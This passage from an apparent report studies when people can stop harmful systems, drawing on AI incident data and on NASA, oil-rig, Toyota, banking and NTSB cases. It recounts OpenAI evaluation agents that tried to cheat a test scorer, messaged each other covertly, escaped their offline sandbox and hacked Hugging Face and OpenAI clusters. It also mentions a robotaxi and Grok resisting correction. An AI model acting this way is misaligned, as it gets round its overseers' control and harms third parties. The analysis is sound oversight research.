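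Perez's hypothetical example of a stop that was available but unused is an operator who could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. The stop could also be classed as absent, because nobody could make the operator use it. Claude and Codex disagreed about whether a stop was available or absent in 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which reduced the number of cases he could attribute to missing authority.

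This boundary matters less for monitors than for Perez, because a monitor who wants the system off can't insist on it, however the operator is classified. Some of the 340 unused stops may therefore also be failures of authority. In others, the operator may never have heard about the harm, or may have heard and reasonably disagreed.

### Machines and autonomous systems

The results vary widely by type of harm and type of system, which the overall figures don't show. The table covers only the 632 cases in which a stop was possible but absent. Each case appears twice, once by type of harm and once by type of system.

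| | Lacked authority | Lacked technology | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Lack of authority to stop the system is thus a good explanation for most cases of defamation, deepfakes or biased classification, but not for most crashes and injuries. Giving someone the right to stop an autonomous system, meaning one that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, would usually have achieved nothing without better technology.

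These findings may not carry over to AI agents like OpenAI's. The table includes only 35 autonomous systems. Of the 30 that lacked the technology needed to stop them, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents. The physical harms include 18 cases in which a chatbot or similar system lacked that technology, mostly involving self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez had not planned this breakdown, and the two models agreed less often about autonomy and type of harm than about what had stopped a system.

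The 20% figure may also understate how much authority matters before a release. Perez coded the Tesla crash by asking what could have interrupted the car. If testers had found the weakness earlier, a regulator or safety team with power over the launch could, without any new technology, have kept Autopilot off the road until Tesla fixed it.

Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez can't say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Systems that resist being stopped, a major worry in AI safety research, appear in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct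 it.

### How reliable are the numbers?

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Chance could account for much of the 80%. If each model had answered "no stop" for a random four-fifths of incidents, they would have agreed on at least 64%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.46 for stops and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most answers fall in one category, but the feasibility figures still deserve much less confidence than the count of stops.

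Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because two models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents the models had agreed on and changed the coding in five. He had picked hard and important cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower than one in five.

The finding that four-fifths of systems were not stopped is fairly robust. Perez decided the closest cases against his own argument, and deciding them the other way raises the figure to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, the figure is 83%.

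The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable because much of it depends on one rule. Perez told the models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority, because he thought the main thing lacking was a legal duty to remove the content. But he accepted that no technology could reliably screen such content before it spreads. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 authority cases. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Reclassifying all of them would go too far, since a platform can delete a deepfake once someone reports it, but the 80% figure deserves little weight.

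A database of harms also under-counts successful stops. Suppose 1,000 AI systems become dangerous, and people stop 600 of them before anyone gets hurt. If the press reports 5% of the stops and half of the 400 harms, the database will contain 30 stops and 200 harms. People will seem to stop 13% of dangerous systems, when they actually stop 60%. The AI Incident Database includes near misses but doesn't label them, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

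The effect is especially strong for monitors inside AI companies. When a tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, there is usually nothing to report. Perez's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often such warnings succeed, and better evidence of what happens once a harmful system is in use.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened too late to be included in Perez's data, and it involved autonomous software agents, which are very rare in that data. It is also much better documented than most incidents, including in a long technical report from OpenAI.

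OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and had switched off some safeguards to see how much the models could do. None of its models had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't have that check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

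Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through an AI system that sorts its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff then closed the entry point, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. The company published its account on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

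It is harder to say who stopped the agents. Hugging Face could evict them only from its own systems, and they kept attacking OpenAI's internal research systems until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down. They could not determine why the runs ended early, so part of the attack may have ended without anyone deciding to end it.

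OpenAI made the final stop. One of its security tools raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

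### The earlier chances to stop

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had both missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The distinction matters because the authority to halt a deployment can't help people who have missed the sign.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and some agents reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI had known since May, but more exactly, one team knew. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board and did not understand what the communication between agents meant.

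The clearest opportunity to stop the agents came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. They understood that the agents were using an internal service to communicate and to move through the network. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On Perez's scale, this counts as a stop that was available but not used.

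On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the internal service. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July by a different route. OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack by keeping the evaluations paused until someone understood why agents were communicating.

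### Monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. But it used the system mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents, and did not run it during the evaluation. Monitoring would have shown that one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered how it would help with the task.

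OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after the attack using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

Charnock and colleagues attribute incidents like this one to weak internal monitoring and containment. That supports the explanation that nobody detected the danger, at least during the days of the attack. But the monitoring technology existed, and OpenAI had decided where to use it. If it had thought to ask, a safety team with the right to refuse sign-off for any unmonitored evaluation could have changed that decision.

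### Did anyone lack the authority to stop it?

OpenAI's report does not mention anyone who wanted to halt the evaluation and was refused. The responders took a whole internal service offline on 5 July, so at least some of them could interrupt research work. Commercial pressure is not an obvious explanation either, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible, and pausing one internal test would have cost far less than delaying a product. The staff on call in June seem to have misjudged the danger, perhaps because OpenAI's models had often cheated on tests before.

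The alarm of 27 June was genuine, and the responders had confirmed it. More authority would not have helped, but a different default could have. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted for severe alerts, staff who received the same alert would have had to pause the run even if they thought it harmless.

Authority may still have played a smaller part. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity after an alert about misaligned behaviour, and who may approve restarting it, which suggests this was unclear in June and July. The team that noticed the problem in May might have pushed harder if it had known whom to tell and what that person could do. Wijk and colleagues can't settle this because their study covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation. The only detailed account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July comes from OpenAI, which does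 not name the people who made them.

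## What happened in other industries when people had, or lacked, the right to stop work?

Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of why its responders let the ExploitGym evaluation continue before the attack on Hugging Face. The record is fuller for spaceflight, oil drilling and banking because official investigators questioned the people involved in several disasters and published their findings. Car manufacturing provides an example of ordinary workers stopping production every day.

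### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had spent the previous evening trying to postpone the launch.

Rubber O-rings harden in the cold, and the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past the first O-ring than on any other. On a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

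That recommendation was close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. According to testimony published by the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, two engineers kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

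Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch by standing by its initial recommendation against it, but its engineers could only advise the managers who made the decision. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers reversed the recommendation at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to accommodate a major customer.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to try to prove that the motor would fail. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers, had no data to quantify his fear. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that no one could have proved that all the joints would fail, since five of them held on launch day.

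NASA could stop a launch, and had called off an attempt only hours earlier because of crosswinds. But it had no launch rule for joint temperature, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected to creating one on the eve of a flight. He warned that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April.

The four most senior officials whom the Challenger commission asked, including the launch director, had not heard of Thiokol's objection to launching in the cold. Mulloy's superior at NASA had decided not to report it to them. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known. Hindsight may have influenced that testimony, but Hardy, another NASA manager, had refused to overrule the contractor before the disaster. A working right to escalate the objection might therefore have saved the crew, even if the engineers had no veto.

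Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready, could also waive a more formal safeguard that might have held them back. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, meaning a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and the officials above him knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

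Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the telephone conference. The Rogers Commission found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organisations they were supposed to check. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two staff members worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth.

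NASA responded by creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. It planned to expand its safety workforce by about 24% in 1987, and it set up a separate channel for employees to report hazards they felt their managers had not dealt with. But the new office had less power than the commission had wanted, as investigators found after the next disaster.

### Columbia

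On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three attempts to get pictures of the shuttle's wing in orbit. The Defense Department had started to look into one request when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but not the engineers who were analysing the foam strike.

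A manager had said that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory". The engineers did not know what that meant. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to assess it. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

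To take the pictures, the crew would only have had to turn the shuttle and interrupt some experiments. But notes from the time record Ham's view that NASA could do nothing even if it saw damage, and someone who believes that no result could change the decision has no reason to run even an easy check. Foam had also struck earlier shuttles without disaster, so managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

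The board asked NASA whether that belief was correct. NASA concluded that it might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis. By working around the clock, it could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February, and the air on Columbia could have lasted until the 15th. The plan would have required managers to learn of the damage within the first week and everything to go well afterwards. It would also have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem. The board called the rescue "challenging but feasible".

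Early in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's inquiry, NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board found that this "did not reflect reality". Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little. NASA's most senior safety official, Bryan O'Connor, heard about a possible request for pictures of Columbia and deferred to the shuttle's managers. The safety office created after Challenger had no direct authority over safety work in the field, and much of the safety staff still depended on funding from the programme they were checking.

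Columbia is only partly a case of managers overriding monitors. The engineers asked for information and did not get it, but the safety staff never objected. A formal veto would not have helped unless the safety staff had also been willing and equipped to question what the shuttle's managers told them.

Schedule pressure had been building for months. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that the date created undue pressure, but staff described a good deal of it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with the staff.

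### NASA's technical authority

The board traced much of the trouble to the fact that the same shuttle programme controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and exceptions to those requirements. It proposed an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant an exception to a technical standard. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

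The authority would have more power than an adviser because it would own the rules. Mulloy would have needed someone else's approval for each of his six waivers, and the shuttle could not have flown without it. A task force had suggested a similar scheme in 2002, comparing it to three keys. NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one, and a launch would need all three. The board did not think that scheme perfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt flight preparations.

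Its evidence came from organisations with better records. The US Navy's reactor programme, in which the same people are responsible for technical requirements and safety, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had helped achieve a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither record isolates the effect of independence, because the Navy also trains its people intensively and the commercial rockets may have been less mature designs. Strong technical authorities can coexist with demanding schedules, but these figures don't measure how many accidents they prevent.

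NASA at first followed the recommendation fairly closely. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that the agency had given its chief engineer an active role in approving launches, independent of the programme's management and budget. Once NASA had flown its first mission after the disaster, a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, and the chief engineer moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering organisations. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the people who hold it are still funded independently of the programmes they check. If they disagree with a programme's managers, the dispute moves up level by level, to the Administrator if necessary.

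The arrangement was seriously tested in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor both recorded a "no-go" because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that damage would threaten the shuttle more than its crew, who could shelter on the space station until a rescue. Both men accepted his reasoning and did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

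One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right, but the process had improved a great deal since 2003. O'Connor, who had deferred to managers over Columbia, now put his objection in writing, and Griffin, as head of NASA, had to answer it. However, Griffin was also responsible for finishing the space station, so the final decision still rested with someone who had to weigh safety against the schedule. In February 2017, NASA began reviewing whether its technical authority met the intent of the Columbia board (NASA, 2018), which suggests that the matter was still unsettled.

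### Stop-work authority on oil rigs

Offshore drilling companies went further than NASA and gave everyone the right to stop work. On the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP leased from Transocean in the Gulf of Mexico, any worker could halt a job that looked unsafe. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, and the explosion and fire killed eleven people.

That evening the crew had tested whether cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. They released the pressure in the drill pipe. If the well was sealed, the pressure should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A member of the crew put this down to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. BP's representatives on the rig had the crew repeat the test through a different pipe, saw no flow and accepted the result. The National Commission on the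 BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Deep Water*, concluded that the readings clearly showed the well was not sealed.

Nobody needed permission to stop, and the crew had the evidence in front of them but misread it. This supports the rival explanation that oversight fails because nobody recognises the danger. The federal offshore regulator reached a slightly different conclusion after its own investigation. It listed the crew's failure to stop work after repeated warnings as one of the contributing causes.

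Money may have affected how readily people accepted a reassuring explanation. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget, and each extra day cost roughly $1 million. The commission found no proof that anyone knowingly traded safety for money, but noted that many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved time. In a survey commissioned by Transocean and conducted a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of the rig's crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

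In 2013 US regulators made stop-work authority compulsory offshore. Operators must allow all personnel to stop work or refuse a task, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly way, because abandoning a well halfway through an operation can be dangerous. A person with "ultimate work authority" then decides whether the danger has passed, and must document a decision to resume.

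The rule covers restart conditions, which many AI companies' frameworks barely address. But the new right to stop work applies only when danger is imminent, and the crew on the Deepwater Horizon thought the well had passed its test, so they might not have used this right either.

Research on workplace silence suggests several reasons why people don't use the right to stop work. In interviews for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85% of 40 employees said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, and many also expected that speaking up would achieve nothing. In a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, about 2,600 workers reported intervening in roughly two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Many held back because they expected the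 other person to become defensive or angry. The firm sells training in how to intervene, so it had an interest in finding a problem, but the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed also feared how others would react.

Another reason is that people rarely see the choice as one between stopping and carrying on. *Deciding to Stop Work or Deciding How Work Is Done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) argues that workers who meet a hazard usually look for another way to do the job, which is often sensible. The Deepwater Horizon crew made this kind of adjustment when they reran the test through a different pipe and got a result that let them continue.

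### Toyota's cord

Workers at Toyota often use their right to stop work. The Harvard Business School case *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (Mishina, 1992) describes how this works at the company's Kentucky plant. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the assembly line. A light flashes, music plays, and a board displays the workstation's number. The line keeps moving while a team leader hurries over. If the team leader can fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work zone, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise, that section of the line stops.

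A worker who pulls the cord starts a countdown, and the line stops unless someone else prevents it. On average, each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and about one of those pulls stopped the line. The plant lost almost nothing from the others. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts works the same way, but allows 30 minutes to clear the alarm instead of less than one.

Workers need to believe that managers want them to pull the cord that stops the line. General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982 and reopened it two years later as a joint venture under Toyota's management. *Time-and-Motion Regained* (Adler, 1993) reports that about 85% of the new workforce had worked at the old factory. Former employees told the radio programme This American Life in 2010 that under General Motors the line was never supposed to stop, even for an obvious defect. Under Toyota,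 many of the same people pulled the cord, and quality improved sharply. Toyota also changed the training, the organisation of teams and relations with the union, so the cord explains only part of the improvement.

A new car came off the Kentucky line about once a minute, so a one-minute stop delayed about one car. If each car contributed $3,000 to profits and the plant never made up the loss, that stop would cost $3,000. If an AI company would earn $10 million a day from a new model and a monitor held it back for two weeks, the halt would cost $140 million, as much as about 47,000 one-minute stops of the line.

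Halting a release can still be right despite the higher cost, because the harm it could prevent may be larger in the same proportion. But that cost makes it almost impossible to practice. A Toyota worker who pulls the cord a dozen times a shift, for 230 shifts a year, pulls it about 2,800 times and learns from each response which problems deserve it. The safety team at a company that releases four major models a year has only four chances, so it may never have stopped a release before the first time it needs to, and everyone will remember if it stops one by mistake.

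### HBOS and the rank of risk officers

Risk managers at banks are a closer match for AI safety teams than assembly workers are, because their whole job is to warn about risk. HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, collapsed in 2008, and the government and a rival bank, Lloyds TSB, had to rescue it. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk from 2002, had warned that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him, and his job went to a sales manager who, according to Moore, had never worked in risk management.

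HBOS attributed Moore's departure to a reorganisation. KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated and rejected his claim that he had lost his job for raising concerns. As with OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, outsiders had to choose between an employee's account and one the employer had commissioned. Moore's warnings were mainly about the retail bank, while the largest losses, about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, came from lending to companies. His case is therefore weaker evidence that a correct warning was ignored than people often assume.

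The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, had stronger evidence about Moore's successors. It found that the risk function had lower status than the divisions that made the loans, and that successive heads of risk lacked experience of risk management and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A risk officer who hopes to run a lending division next has a good reason not to antagonise it. European law now requires a bank's board, in its supervisory role, to approve the removal of the head of risk. This would make a dismissal like Moore's harder, though it does not let the head of risk block a loan.

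Several studies have examined whether a risk officer's standing predicts how a bank fares. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about seventy large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives or if the officer's pay was higher relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. Higher scores were also linked to smaller extreme losses over the full period from 1995 to 2010.

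In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines at 372 American banks. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board lost less than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

These results fit the idea that monitors need power but do not prove it. Banks choose how much power to give their risk officers, and a cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans for reasons unrelated to the officer's power. As Dessein's model implies, firms are most willing to give power to monitors who already agree with them.

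There is also evidence that appointing a chief risk officer can backfire. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied 157 large American banks and found that banks that did so went on to hold more of the risky new derivatives. They suggest that the officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given level of risk, and that the officers' presence made traders feel less need to be careful. This finding is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when banks created the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much influence it had. An AI company that appoints a head of safety without giving that person any real power could likewise take more risk than before.

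### Why people use some rights to stop and not others

The Toyota cord works largely because pulling it is a routine request for help. Workers don't have to be certain, accuse anyone or decide alone that production should stop. At NASA, by contrast, an engineer who wanted a picture of the shuttle's wing had to show a "mandatory need" and go through managers who thought the matter was closed.

The outcome also depends on what happens when nobody can settle the argument about whether to stop. Crosswinds kept Challenger from launching on 27 January because NASA had agreed on a limit in advance, so no engineer had to prove that the wind would destroy the shuttle. NASA had no such limit for cold, so the next day the doubters had to make their case from scratch, and the launch went ahead. People have less reason to bend a limit if they agree on it before they know which launch it will delay.

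People with the right to stop work can also resist pressure more easily when someone other than the manager of the delayed project controls their pay, promotion and budget. HBOS's heads of risk lacked this protection, as did much of NASA's safety staff in 2003. It was not enough on the Deepwater Horizon, where even a completely secure worker would have had to realise that the test had failed. People who can stop work also need the expertise to recognise when they should, and a colleague whose job is to doubt convenient explanations.

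### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most of this evidence comes from disasters. Commissions don't investigate launches that NASA postponed for no good reason, so the record contains far more cases where people failed to stop work than cases where they stopped it needlessly. Readers can learn from it how a right to stop fails, but they can learn little about how often using one would be a mistake.

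NASA's managers knew the astronauts, and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were protecting their own lives, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on strangers. If people did not use their right to stop work when their colleagues' lives were at stake, AI developers have even less reason to expect staff to use it without prompting. AI developers also face commercial competition, which NASA largely escaped because no rival was about to launch a shuttle and take its customers.

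A limit like the one for crosswinds is harder to write for AI because the risks are often harder to test. Engineers could have put an O-ring in a freezer and measured how slowly it sprang back, but evaluators often have no comparable test for whether an AI model will deceive its users or help with an attack nobody has thought of. A strict limit would therefore probably stop more deployments that were safe.

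An AI model is easier to stop after release than a shuttle is after launch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it later, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A monitor who misses the release date therefore still has a deployment to stop, unless the developer has published the model's weights or the harm has already happened.

That advantage is smaller with AI agents. Perez distinguishes between the simple stop of an escalator, the sequenced shutdown of a process plant and the networked stop of a railway, and puts agents in a fourth class because control over them is spread among many parties. A Toyota worker can see that the line has stopped, but when Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its own systems, the agents were still attacking OpenAI's.

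## When does reporting without the power to halt succeed?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It can't ground an aircraft or close a railway line, only recommend changes, but the organisations it writes to eventually make most of them. Its record is the strongest evidence that monitors can succeed without the power to halt.

### How often the NTSB gets its way

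Roggow's *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (2025) cites a former NTSB official's finding that recipients accepted and carried out over 80% of nearly 9,000 recommendations issued between 1967 and 1995. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists acceptance rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates vary so little that they are probably cumulative, which would hide a bad year.

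More recent counts come from the NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

| Recipients | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2024 | 79 | 20 | 80% |
| All, 2025 | 113 | 12 | 90% |
| Federal transport agencies and Coast Guard, 2024 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Federal transport agencies and Coast Guard, 2025 | 36 | 7 | 84% |
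| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both years | 27 | 14 | 66% |

The NTSB itself judges whether a response to its recommendations is acceptable. It counts an alternative that achieves the same aim as a success, and counts closures separately for each recipient. Its staff also help write recommendations that recipients are likely to act on, so a high acceptance rate may partly reflect modest requests.

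The rate also leaves out every recommendation that is still open, and closing one usually takes several years. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* lists 1,113 open recommendations at the end of September 2024. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the responses of federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard to 197 open recommendations unacceptable. Suppose recipients adopt 60 of 100 recommendations, openly refuse 10 and put off the other 30 indefinitely. The acceptance rate would be 86%, although they had adopted only 60%.

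Even so, 60% would be a good record for a body that can't order anyone to do anything.

### Why recipients comply

In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Part of its controls had come apart because a lock ring was missing. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the manufacturer responded by rewriting its maintenance manual, making the ring a single-use part and warning operators about unapproved seals. Rewriting a manual is a small burden compared with being blamed for a second crash. The NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026.

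Federal agencies must also respond to the NTSB's recommendations. PHMSA, which regulates pipelines and hazardous materials, acknowledges its legal duty to do so on its page *NTSB Safety Recommendations*. The NTSB publishes its correspondence with recipients and reports refusals by federal transport agencies to Congress. An official who refuses a recommendation must therefore give reasons that reporters and bereaved families can read after a later accident.

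An agency that must answer a recommendation can still disagree with it. Since 2016 the NTSB has asked the FAA to require flight data recorders, and monitoring of the data, on charter and other on-demand flights, and it has repeated the request five times. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, in *Up in the Air*, counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the NTSB to repeat it, though recorders might not have prevented those deaths. They also found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 aviation recommendations that had received unacceptable responses.

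The FAA must weigh the cost of a major new rule against its benefits, but the NTSB can make recommendations without doing so. A monitor that doesn't bear the cost of its recommendations has little reason to leave out expensive ones, so the FAA may be right to refuse some of the NTSB's.

Public attention doesn't guarantee quick action either. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the NTSB complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being addressed. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that the House and Senate had each passed a bill but had gone into August recess without agreeing on a final version.

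### Fifty years of train control

On 20 August 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. On 23 October 1970 the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether to require automatic train control at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains. A columnist in Railway Age points out that the NTSB was requesting a feasibility study, so dating its demand for the modern system from 1970 is a slight exaggeration.

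That system, positive train control, automatically slows or stops a train that is speeding or about to pass a signal. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. According to Metro Magazine, the original deadline of December 2015 moved to 2018 and then, for some railways, to 2020. The NTSB (2021) announced that it would close three key recommendations after the railways met the final deadline of 31 December 2020.

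By then the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, the last in 2019. The Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* lists 298 deaths and 6,763 injuries from these accidents.

The NTSB had public attention, an official recipient with the power to make rules, and decades to persuade it. But the remedy was very expensive: when the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the rule that Congress had ordered, it estimated that the costs would be about twenty times the safety benefits. If that estimate was roughly right, the regulator had a defensible reason for not acting earlier. The railways installed the system across their networks only after Congress required it. The NTSB's reports probably helped persuade Congress, so reporting did succeed here, though slowly. The delay is also an argument for giving monitors the power to halt.

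### Committees that watch clinical trials

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new treatment, so the people running the trial may not notice if the treatment is doing harm. A data monitoring committee of outside experts examines the results for each group during the trial. It usually advises the trial's sponsor or steering committee, which decides whether to stop the trial.

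Some committees have simple stopping rules. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. After the first 80 patients, the trial ends if fewer than half of the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if that group's rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than the control group's. If 20% means percentage points, and 10 of 40 control patients (25%) had major complications, the trial would end if at least 18 of 40 experimental patients (45%) had them.

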